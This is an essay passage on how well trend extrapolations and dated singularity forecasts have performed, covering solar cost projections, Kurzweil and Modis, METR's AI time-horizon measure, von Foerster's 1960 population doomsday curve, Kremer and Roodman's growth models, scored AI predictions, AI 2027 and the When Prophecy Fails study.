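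Simple trends have also beaten far more detailed models. Before 2020, nine research teams published 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Their models represented the economy, the energy system and the climate together, and governments use such models in climate policy. Way and colleagues report that the average projection was a fall of 2.6 per cent a year and that none reached 6 per cent, while the actual fall was 15 per cent a year.

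The average projection put solar power's costs in 2020 at 77 per cent of their 2010 level. Even a fall of 6 per cent a year would have left them at 54 per cent, but they fell to about 20 per cent. Continuing solar power's earlier decline of about 10 per cent a year would have given a forecast of 35 per cent, which is too high but closer than any of the 2,905 projections. Way and colleagues add that a forecast made in 2010 with Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the models' results.

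The comparison is a little unfair, since the modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts. Many of their models also contained Wright's law, but the modellers had added limits on how fast solar power could spread and floors below which its cost could not fall. Costs later fell below those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such floors exist. So the episode doesn't show that knowing causes makes forecasts worse, because the modellers had guessed at the causes, and their guesses all made solar power look more expensive. Experts can also err in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond note that American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

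### Growth that levels off

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns goes further than Moore's law. He claims that computing gets exponentially cheaper and that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. In his book, he expected twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate to take only fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth to take seven.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess repeatedly halves the time needed for as much change as in the whole twentieth century. He calculates that after fifteen rounds, some 27 years on, that much change would take about eight hours, which he calls absurd. But exponential growth doesn't imply repeated halving. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive blocks of twenty years' progress at the starting rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two are close to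 Kurzweil's figures, but the later ones shrink too slowly for the whole series to fit into a finite period. Bess has extended a hyperbolic curve, which Kurzweil's rule does not produce. His broader point, that real exponential processes exhaust themselves, is sounder. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, stops once it has used up its fuel or blown it apart.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis turned this point into a detailed argument. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, holds that all natural growth follows an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few of them, then quickly, then slowly again as the grass runs out. The growth rate is proportional both to the growth achieved so far and to the growth that remains, which gives the formula

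*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date at which the curve is halfway there, and *a* sets its steepness. Early on, this curve is almost identical to an exponential one.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Excess of the exponential over the S-curve | Ceiling as a multiple of the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
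| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis thinks nobody could confuse the two curves once they differ by 15 per cent. He argues that a growth process can't seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its ceiling. Kurzweil says his trends are just reaching the "knee" where they begin to transform society, so Modis concludes that they have at most a 14-fold increase left, far too little for a singularity.

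This conclusion depends on the claim about a tenth, which Modis supports with a few cases such as American oil production and world population. The formula allows a process to transform society at a thousandth of its ceiling. The data can't help because, as the table shows, a curve at 1 per cent of its ceiling looks the same as one with no ceiling.

Forecasts from S-curves can be as wrong as forecasts from exponentials. Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's newest large processor then had about 3 billion, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Ultra processor of 2022 had 114 billion, split equally between two joined pieces of silicon. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of people within ten years, but by 2022 well over half were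 online. His forecast for AIDS was more accurate. A curve he fitted to data up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all American deaths, and the figures for the following years stayed close to the curve.

His forecast of world population depends heavily on which years of data he uses. The curve he fitted to the years from 1900 to 2009 flattens during this century. The one he fitted to the last two thousand years reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about 2700, an estimate he admits is highly uncertain.

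Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one saturates, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, so the overall trend stays exponential. He accepts that this trend must eventually level off, but expects that to happen only after the singularity. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling, and that the small ones get shorter as the ceiling approaches. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where XP had lasted longest before a successor appeared and the next two versions had lasted or would last little more than half as long. He concluded that Windows was at least two-thirds exhausted and would probably reach its end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years before its successor appeared, longer than XP.

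Modis is surely right that the larger curve has a ceiling too, but neither he nor Kurzweil has a reliable way to find it, so Kurzweil has no grounds for placing it safely beyond the singularity. The history of computing offers Kurzweil's reply some support. Computing has moved from mechanical parts through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to chips, and long-term studies have found that progress sped up. But each change needed an invention that arrived before the old technology stalled, and a handful of successes is weak evidence that the next invention will come on time.

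### Trends that happened to last

People who look for exponential trends will find them, because trends that stopped are easy to forget. According to Way and colleagues, the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Coal costs about what it did in 1890. Capturing carbon dioxide from industrial sources has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

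Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because there was too little evidence that their costs were falling. They judged this from each technology's complete record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Suppose a technology got cheaper for eight years and then more expensive for twelve. A forecaster in the eighth year would have extended the fall and been badly wrong, but the technology might have been dropped from the test. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out various data made little difference to their basic results, but this doesn't show what adding failures would do. Their tests are therefore good evidence of how fast a lasting trend will continue, but weaker evidence that a trend will last.

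The price of computing is still a strong case, because it has fallen for about a century. Kurzweil's chart of milestones is a much weaker one. He took fifteen lists of important events, such as the origin of life, agriculture, printing and the personal computer. He then plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line, and he concludes that biology and technology form a single accelerating process.

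A list of events can produce such a line even if history is not accelerating. Suppose a historian picks events from 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 62 years ago because people remember more of the recent past. Each gap is half the time since the earlier event, so the points form an almost perfect line on which the gaps shrink to zero at the present day. A historian who made such a list in 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500. Using fifteen lists guards against one author's whims, but not against a habit that all the authors share.

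Modis calculated that if the milestones followed an exponential pattern, the year 2025 would contain more of them than the entire twentieth century. He thought such milestones were already overdue in 2012. It is hard to say whether he was right, because nobody has a rule for counting milestones. A supporter could count a hundred in the AI advances of 2025 where a sceptic could count one or none.

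### From cheaper computing to intelligence

The price of computing can at least be measured, but even prices are hard to compare across decades. Farmer and Lafond say that finding units that keep the same meaning over time is a ubiquitous problem, since a television today is a very different product from one made fifty years ago. They believe better units would make their forecasts more accurate.

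Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an idea of how accurate Kurzweil's date could be if only price mattered. In their data, the price of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, or about 39 per cent, with a σ of 0.24. With 38 years of such data and shocks that come in runs, a forecast 40 years ahead has a one-sigma error of a factor of about 20. At that speed the price falls 20-fold in six years, so the date at which it reaches a given level is uncertain by only about six years either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since they had little data for testing the formula beyond 20 years and it makes no allowance for the trend levelling off.

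The weak step in Kurzweil's forecast is the one from the price of computing to the singularity. No past data connect computing per dollar to machine intelligence, so there is no trend to extrapolate at this step and no way to calculate an error.

### METR's time horizon

Since 2025, most forecasts of AI from trends have relied on a measure of capability that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, calls the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

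To measure it, METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Where nobody succeeded, it estimates the length. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and a program checks their results. For each system, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

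The horizon has grown very fast. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) recounts that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could do tasks that take a programmer about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and its GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compares METR's chart with Moore's law and describes AI companies competing to beat one another's scores.

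METR has published several doubling times, and the differences are large once they compound.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Models since 2023, revised tasks of January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |

The choice of starting year explains part of the difference, because progress has been faster since 2023. The rest comes from changes to the tasks. When METR (2026) revised them, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. Lower early estimates and higher late ones made the trend line steeper, although no AI system had changed. METR noted that the new doubling time was within the margin of error of the old one.

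Estimates of the longest horizons are unreliable because METR needs tasks that a system fails to find that system's limit, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The table gives the figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data in October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
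| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that its true horizon could be shorter than GPT-5.2's estimate or ten times as long. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, in a post that Lee quotes. The choice of success rate also matters. Between the last two models, the 50 per cent horizon doubled, but the 80 per cent horizon rose by only 4 minutes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of these systems. He was writing in May 2026, when a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, reached 16 hours and alarmed many people online.

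The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would move the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had used better programmers to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it had.

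The doublings may also not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes 2 minutes, but that above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024, which may account for some of the speed-up since 2023. It also makes the later gains more impressive, because they came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

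### What the trend can forecast

If the trend continues, it gives useful forecasts of the horizon itself. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and must double 7.4 times to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. An AI system would reach that level in autumn 2028 if each doubling takes 131 days, or in mid-2030 if each takes seven months. Starting from either end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 moves the earlier date only to late 2027 or early 2029. As with transistors, growth is so fast that even a large error in the level changes the date only modestly.

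Such a forecast concerns tasks like METR's, which differ from most work in ways METR itself has listed. A program must be able to score the result, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers these differences so serious that the measure is almost useless for judging whether AI will replace workers. Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and recruited them from its own network. These are good reasons not to assume that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can do any 12-hour job. They are weaker arguments against the trend, since a narrow test can still measure real progress.

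Evidence from workplaces suggests that progress there is slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data published by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam found that AI systems handle far shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. The comparison is imperfect, because four months is a short period and staff choose which tasks to hand over. Still, Kurzweil's milestones don't allow this kind of check.

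METR released an update to its test on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI companies train their models largely on problems with checkable answers, so progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to choosing a research question, which a machine would need to do to improve AI on its own.

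Even if the horizon covered every kind of work, a forecaster who wanted to date a singularity would still have to choose a threshold, as Kurzweil did, and argue for it separately. A faster curve would not provide a date either. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake that ruins the task once in every ten hours of work, on average. Its 50 per cent horizon is then about seven hours. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the horizon, and eliminating them makes it infinite. The chart would then contain a mathematical singularity, but the machine might only be doing reliably what skilled people already do.

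Extrapolation also assumes that whatever produced the past data will keep working in the same way. For AI, this includes rapid growth in spending on chips and data centres, which can't outpace the economy indefinitely. An intelligence explosion would also break the assumption, because machines would take over the work that people did while the trend was forming, and progress would rise above the old curve. A trend in the right abilities could therefore help to estimate when machines will become better than people at designing AI, which is the condition in Good's claim. But it can't support his conclusion that an intelligence explosion would follow, because the past data don't cover such machines.

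## How have dated predictions of a singularity turned out?

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in 1960, predicted a singularity on that date, when the number of people on Earth would become infinite. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their subtitle made the prediction conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. Population did not keep growing that way, and a little over 8 billion people were alive on the predicted date.

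### Infinite population

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to them. If *t* is the year, their formula for the population is

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Halving the years left doubles the population, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

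The curve fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The predicted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* had already reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

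The next table compares the formula's population figures with the World Bank's, from FRED's *Population, Total for World*. It also compares the yearly growth rate the formula implies (0.99 divided by the years left) with actual growth over the following year.

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
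| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 0.8% |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. The follow-ups listed on the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's website include a 1987 piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the end of this pattern to around 1993. In the World Bank's figures, the population fell below the formula's curve a year or two later. By 2025 the formula gave 96 billion people, while the actual population was 8.2 billion.

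The growth rate was a better test of the prediction than the total population, because it departed from the formula much earlier. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak to 1963, at over 2 per cent a year. The growth rate dropped below the formula's rate in about 1974, some twenty years before the total dropped below the formula's total. A total is the sum of all past growth, so it can stay close to a curve long after the process behind the curve has changed.

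Von Foerster and his colleagues had been confident partly because they were extending a two-thousand-year record by only 4 per cent, although over that extension their curve rose from 3 billion people to infinity. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But those margins only measure how precisely each ruler could have located the end of the curve if growth followed it all the way.

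### Richer families

The 1960 article attributed the acceleration to human cooperation. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as the bottle fills. People can talk to one another and work together against nature, the article argued, so a larger population may live better and grow faster.

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into a model with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so twice as many people means technology improves twice as fast. The second assumption comes from Malthus: technology limits how many people the land can feed. If *p* is the population, *A* the level of technology and *g* the average person's research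 productivity, then

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

growth rate of *p* = (growth rate of *A*) / (1 − *α*)

where *α*, a number below 1, measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. Putting the first line into the second makes the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is von Foerster's curve with an exponent of 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. In his main estimate, each extra billion people added 0.52 percentage points to yearly growth, and predicted growth at zero population was close to zero, as the model requires. Estimates of ancient populations are little better than educated guesses, so he also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted, about 12,000 years ago. If the model is right, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have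 developed technology fastest. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa were ahead, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This order matches his prediction, though there are only a few cases and the regions differed in much besides size.

With 8.2 billion people, a rate of 0.52 percentage points per billion would mean population growth of 4.3 per cent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 per cent. Kremer's simple model assumes that population instantly catches up with whatever the land can feed, so nobody ever gets richer. He explains the difference by dropping that assumption. Population can only grow so fast, so once technology improves faster, income per person rises. At low incomes, this means more surviving children, but at higher incomes it means fewer, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. Population growth therefore speeds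 up for thousands of years and then slows, without famine or overcrowding.

He wrote thirty years after growth had peaked, so the slowdown can't count as a successful prediction. But his account is much more informative than the curve, because it identifies which step in the growth process stopped working. People kept having ideas, and those ideas kept increasing the supply of food and goods, but families stopped having more children as they grew richer.

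Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. That is slightly unfair, because von Foerster knew that a lower birth rate would stop his curve but misjudged how likely it was. The article ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a way to cut the birth rate to about half its level, or a little over two children per family, and warned that this would be extraordinarily difficult. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the current figure at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Some governments pushed births down, China's by force, but there was never a worldwide control mechanism.

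The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) writes in *1960* that slower population growth cancelled the singularity that year. He adds that AI could restore the broken link between wealth and the number of researchers, because a society could buy artificial researchers instead of raising human ones. This would revive the forecast only if money can buy researchers as productive as people, and two thousand years of population data provide no evidence on whether it can.

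### Infinite output

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* finds that economic output, like population, grew faster than exponentially for most of recorded history. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits an even steeper curve to world output from the year 1 to 1973, with output inversely proportional to the square of the years left until the singularity. It notes that with these data, von Foerster could have predicted an "economic doomsday" on Saturday, 23 July 2005. The formula gives world output in 2000 as about $560 trillion at 1990 prices, but the actual figure was about $37 trillion.

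David Roodman, an economic researcher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He modelled world output since 10,000 BC with random shocks, which gave a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. He wanted to test the ordinary expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. In his model, starting from output in 2019, an explosion to infinity was instead "essentially inevitable", with a median date of 2047.

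Roodman regarded this as implausible, since output can't become infinite, but he kept the model. When he let the economy use up natural resources, the model no longer produced infinities, and an explosion could lead to a collapse instead. He concluded that the long-run tendency is towards instability and that a wide range of futures is credible. He also reported that growth in recent decades had been steadier than his model predicted.

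The curve fitted to data up to 1973 put the explosion 32 years after its last observation, and Roodman's median put it 28 years after his. The two models are different, so the comparison is rough. But if growth stays steady and the method keeps placing the explosion about thirty years ahead, the date will move later with each update of the data. Roodman reads his result as a warning against assuming that steady growth is permanent, which is much easier to defend than the year 2047.

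### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The best-known dates predicted for machines have a shorter record. Good's first guess, 1978, was wrong, and so was his later view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. The second error was mild if "more probable than not" meant 51 per cent, since his Brier score would then be 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

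Vinge's range for the arrival of an intelligence greater than ours, 2005 to 2030, is still open. He was right that none would arrive before 2005. Whether he is right about 2030 may depend on who is judging, because he never said how to recognise such an intelligence, and Musk and Wang already disagreed in November 2026 about whether one had arrived.

Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 are also in the future, but he made many smaller predictions for earlier dates. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has chapters on what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and 2029. In October 2010 he published his own assessment of the predictions for 2009. Of 147 predictions, he marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent, the figure his supporters usually quote.

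Other people have given the predictions far lower marks. In 2012, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* checked a dozen of the predictions for 2009 and found one correct, four partly correct and seven wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised a larger test. He divided the chapter into 172 predictions and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They chose true or weakly true 42 per cent of the time.

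Some of the gap comes from dates. Kurzweil counted 12 predictions as essentially correct because the technology arrived a year or two late, though without them he would still have 78 per cent. More of the gap comes from how he interpreted his predictions. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009. No single machine came close, but he replied to a critic that Google's computers together counted as one. He had also written that people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition existed in 2009, so a generous reader can see the prediction as a good one, but hardly anybody wrote that way.

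Even a neutral percentage would be hard to interpret. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, and a safe prediction counts as much as a daring one, so nobody can say how an ordinary engineer would have scored in 1999. Being right about four times in ten on detailed claims a decade ahead is respectable, but it is much less reliable than a law of accelerating returns would suggest.

Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with a larger group of volunteers and about a hundred predictions for 2019. They judged about a quarter to be true or weakly true and more than half to be outright false. Contrary to his predictions, keyboards were still common, and most people did not talk to computers through gestures and speech. Kurzweil tended to be right about what machines would be able to do but wrong about how soon everyone would use them. Some of the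 failed predictions came true later. For example, he expected people to have begun forming relationships with artificial companions by 2019, an idea that seemed odd that year but was often in the news by 2025.

Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass for human in conversation by 2029 may turn out to be his best. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, had participants hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and say which was which. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor calls for much longer interviews with expert judges, so the result doesn't settle it. But the forecast, which many researchers found absurd in 1999, now looks about right, or even cautious.

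Kurzweil's explanation has done less well. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but the systems that passed the five-minute test learned from enormous quantities of text, and their design draws only loosely on neuroscience. A success in 2029 would therefore support his view that cheaper computing leads to machine intelligence by some route, but it would give little support to his explanation of how that happens.

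### Always twenty years away

A few famous forecasters may be unrepresentative, so Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a larger collection of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012). Their database contained 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level machines. They reduced each of these timelines to a single year and looked for patterns.

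Over a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts were as likely to do this as journalists and other amateurs. The predictions that had already failed by 2012 also looked just like those still open. This is the most troubling result, because it means nobody could have picked out the bad forecasts by their time frame or by who made them.

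They also tested Kelly's remark that people always predict a utopia within their own lifetime. If he were right, the predicted dates would cluster just before each forecaster's expected death. They found no such cluster, and AI Impacts, working from a corrected version of the same data, found almost no relation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. The hope of personal rescue may explain some individual forecasts, but it doesn't explain why forecasters so often put the date about twenty years away.

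Armstrong and Sotala suspected that twenty years is a convenient distance because it is near enough to be exciting and far enough away that the forecaster will have retired. More charitably, a forecaster may keep moving her date back while holding a consistent view. If she thinks there is a 3.5 per cent chance each year that a breakthrough will bring human-level AI, her median date is about twenty years away, and if nothing happens it will still be about twenty years away next year.

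It can't be consistent for ever, though. If the chance of success is 3.5 per cent each year, the chance of fifty years without success is only about 17 per cent. A forecaster who had started in 1962 should have begun to suspect by 2012 that her yearly figure was too high, but the predictions in the database show no sign that forecasters made this adjustment.

These predictions are also an unrepresentative sample. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a prediction in public expect AI sooner than similar people who answer surveys, presumably because people who expect it in two centuries rarely write articles about it. The study is strong evidence that public predictions made up to 2012 were uninformative, but weaker evidence about what the whole field believed.

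### Forecasts that were too cautious

Since then, the larger errors have often been underestimates of progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on standard tests. One was MATH, a set of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters, who had good records and money at stake, expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3 per cent, close to what they had expected for 2025.

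The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people who have repeatedly done better than others at predicting world events. It asked them when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

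The institute calculated that superforecasters had given this only a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. The Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, close to Camping's 1, the worst possible score. Even Yudkowsky, who defended the intelligence explosion and expected rapid progress, did only somewhat better. He put the chance at 16 per cent or more when he argued about the question with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave 8 per cent. A forecast of 16 per cent scores about 0.71.

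These failures undermine the idea that predictions about AI are always too optimistic. But they concern exams with checkable answers, and a forecaster who was far too cautious about AI winning a mathematics medal could still be too optimistic about AI running a research programme.

Longer forecasts have moved with the evidence. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The same respondents did not see a 50 per cent chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* until 2116. A job is a set of tasks, so the two answers should be close together. The wording of the question produced a 69-year gap, which is a good reason to treat both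 dates as only rough indications of researchers' mood.

In 2020, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, put the first general AI system about fifty years away. By early 2025, the median forecast was around 2031. Forecasters pushed it back by about two years during 2025, as some new models disappointed people.

### AI 2027

The most widely read recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Alexander and two others. In the scenario, an AI company has a superhuman AI programmer by March 2027, uses it to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The forecasters were less confident than the title suggests. They thought 2027 was plausible and perhaps the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's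 was later.

A scenario this detailed is easy to check. In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the numerical predictions had been very roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. For instance, they had expected AI systems to solve 85 per cent of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best solved about 75 per cent.

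At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028, and superintelligence would follow in the spring of 2029. This assumes a constant shortfall, which is doubtful because the scenario depends on each advance speeding up the next. Like Kurzweil, the team assessed its own predictions, but it gave itself a low score where the numbers left little room for interpretation.

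Critics had found a deeper problem in the model behind the dates. One of its curves for METR's time horizon made each doubling take 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, any number of doublings fits within 50 months. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on nearly the same schedule whatever the starting horizon, so even a horizon of nanoseconds would have made little difference. As with von Foerster's curve, once a forecaster has chosen a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date, the data do little more than shift that date.

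Lifland acknowledged several of titotal's criticisms, and in December 2025 the team replaced the model with one that describes the automation of AI research in more detail. The new model predicted fully automated programming about three years later than the old one had. Kokotajlo had already been telling people "around 2030". In April 2026 he and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because time horizons had been doubling faster than they had assumed.

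### When Prophecy Fails

People who change the date of a predicted catastrophe invite comparison with the group described in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The small group formed around Dorothy Martin, a housewife from suburban Chicago. She said that beings from another planet had told her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the night before. Researchers joined the group undercover. No saucer or flood came. According to the book, members who had given up jobs and possessions believed more strongly afterward, and people who had avoided publicity began trying to win converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it painful to keep beliefs that conflict with the facts or with their own conduct, and will adjust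 some of those beliefs to relieve the pain.

Critics of singularity forecasts often treat this as the normal response to a failed date. Thomas Kelly's 2025 article "Debunking *When Prophecy Fails*" disputes the study, drawing on Festinger's papers, some of which had only recently become available. Kelly found that the group had been looking for converts well before December. After the flood failed to arrive, members soon stopped trying to persuade anyone, the group broke up, and Martin took back the prediction. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken let the members treat him as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had helped bring about the events at the climax of the book.

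If Kelly is right, the believers best known for doubling down after a failed prediction actually gave up their belief. Some people do hold on after a failure, as Camping did in May 2011. But critics can't assume that AI forecasters who keep making forecasts after a missed date are following a law of psychology, because little of the main evidence for that law remains.

A better comparison is how they revised their dates. Camping only moved his dates later, after each had failed, and all he learned from events was that he had been wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later and then earlier, both times before the original date had arrived, and both times they cited measurements. If the measurements had gone the other way, they would presumably have moved their dates the other way too, whereas no such measurements could have changed a prophecy based on the date of Noah's flood.

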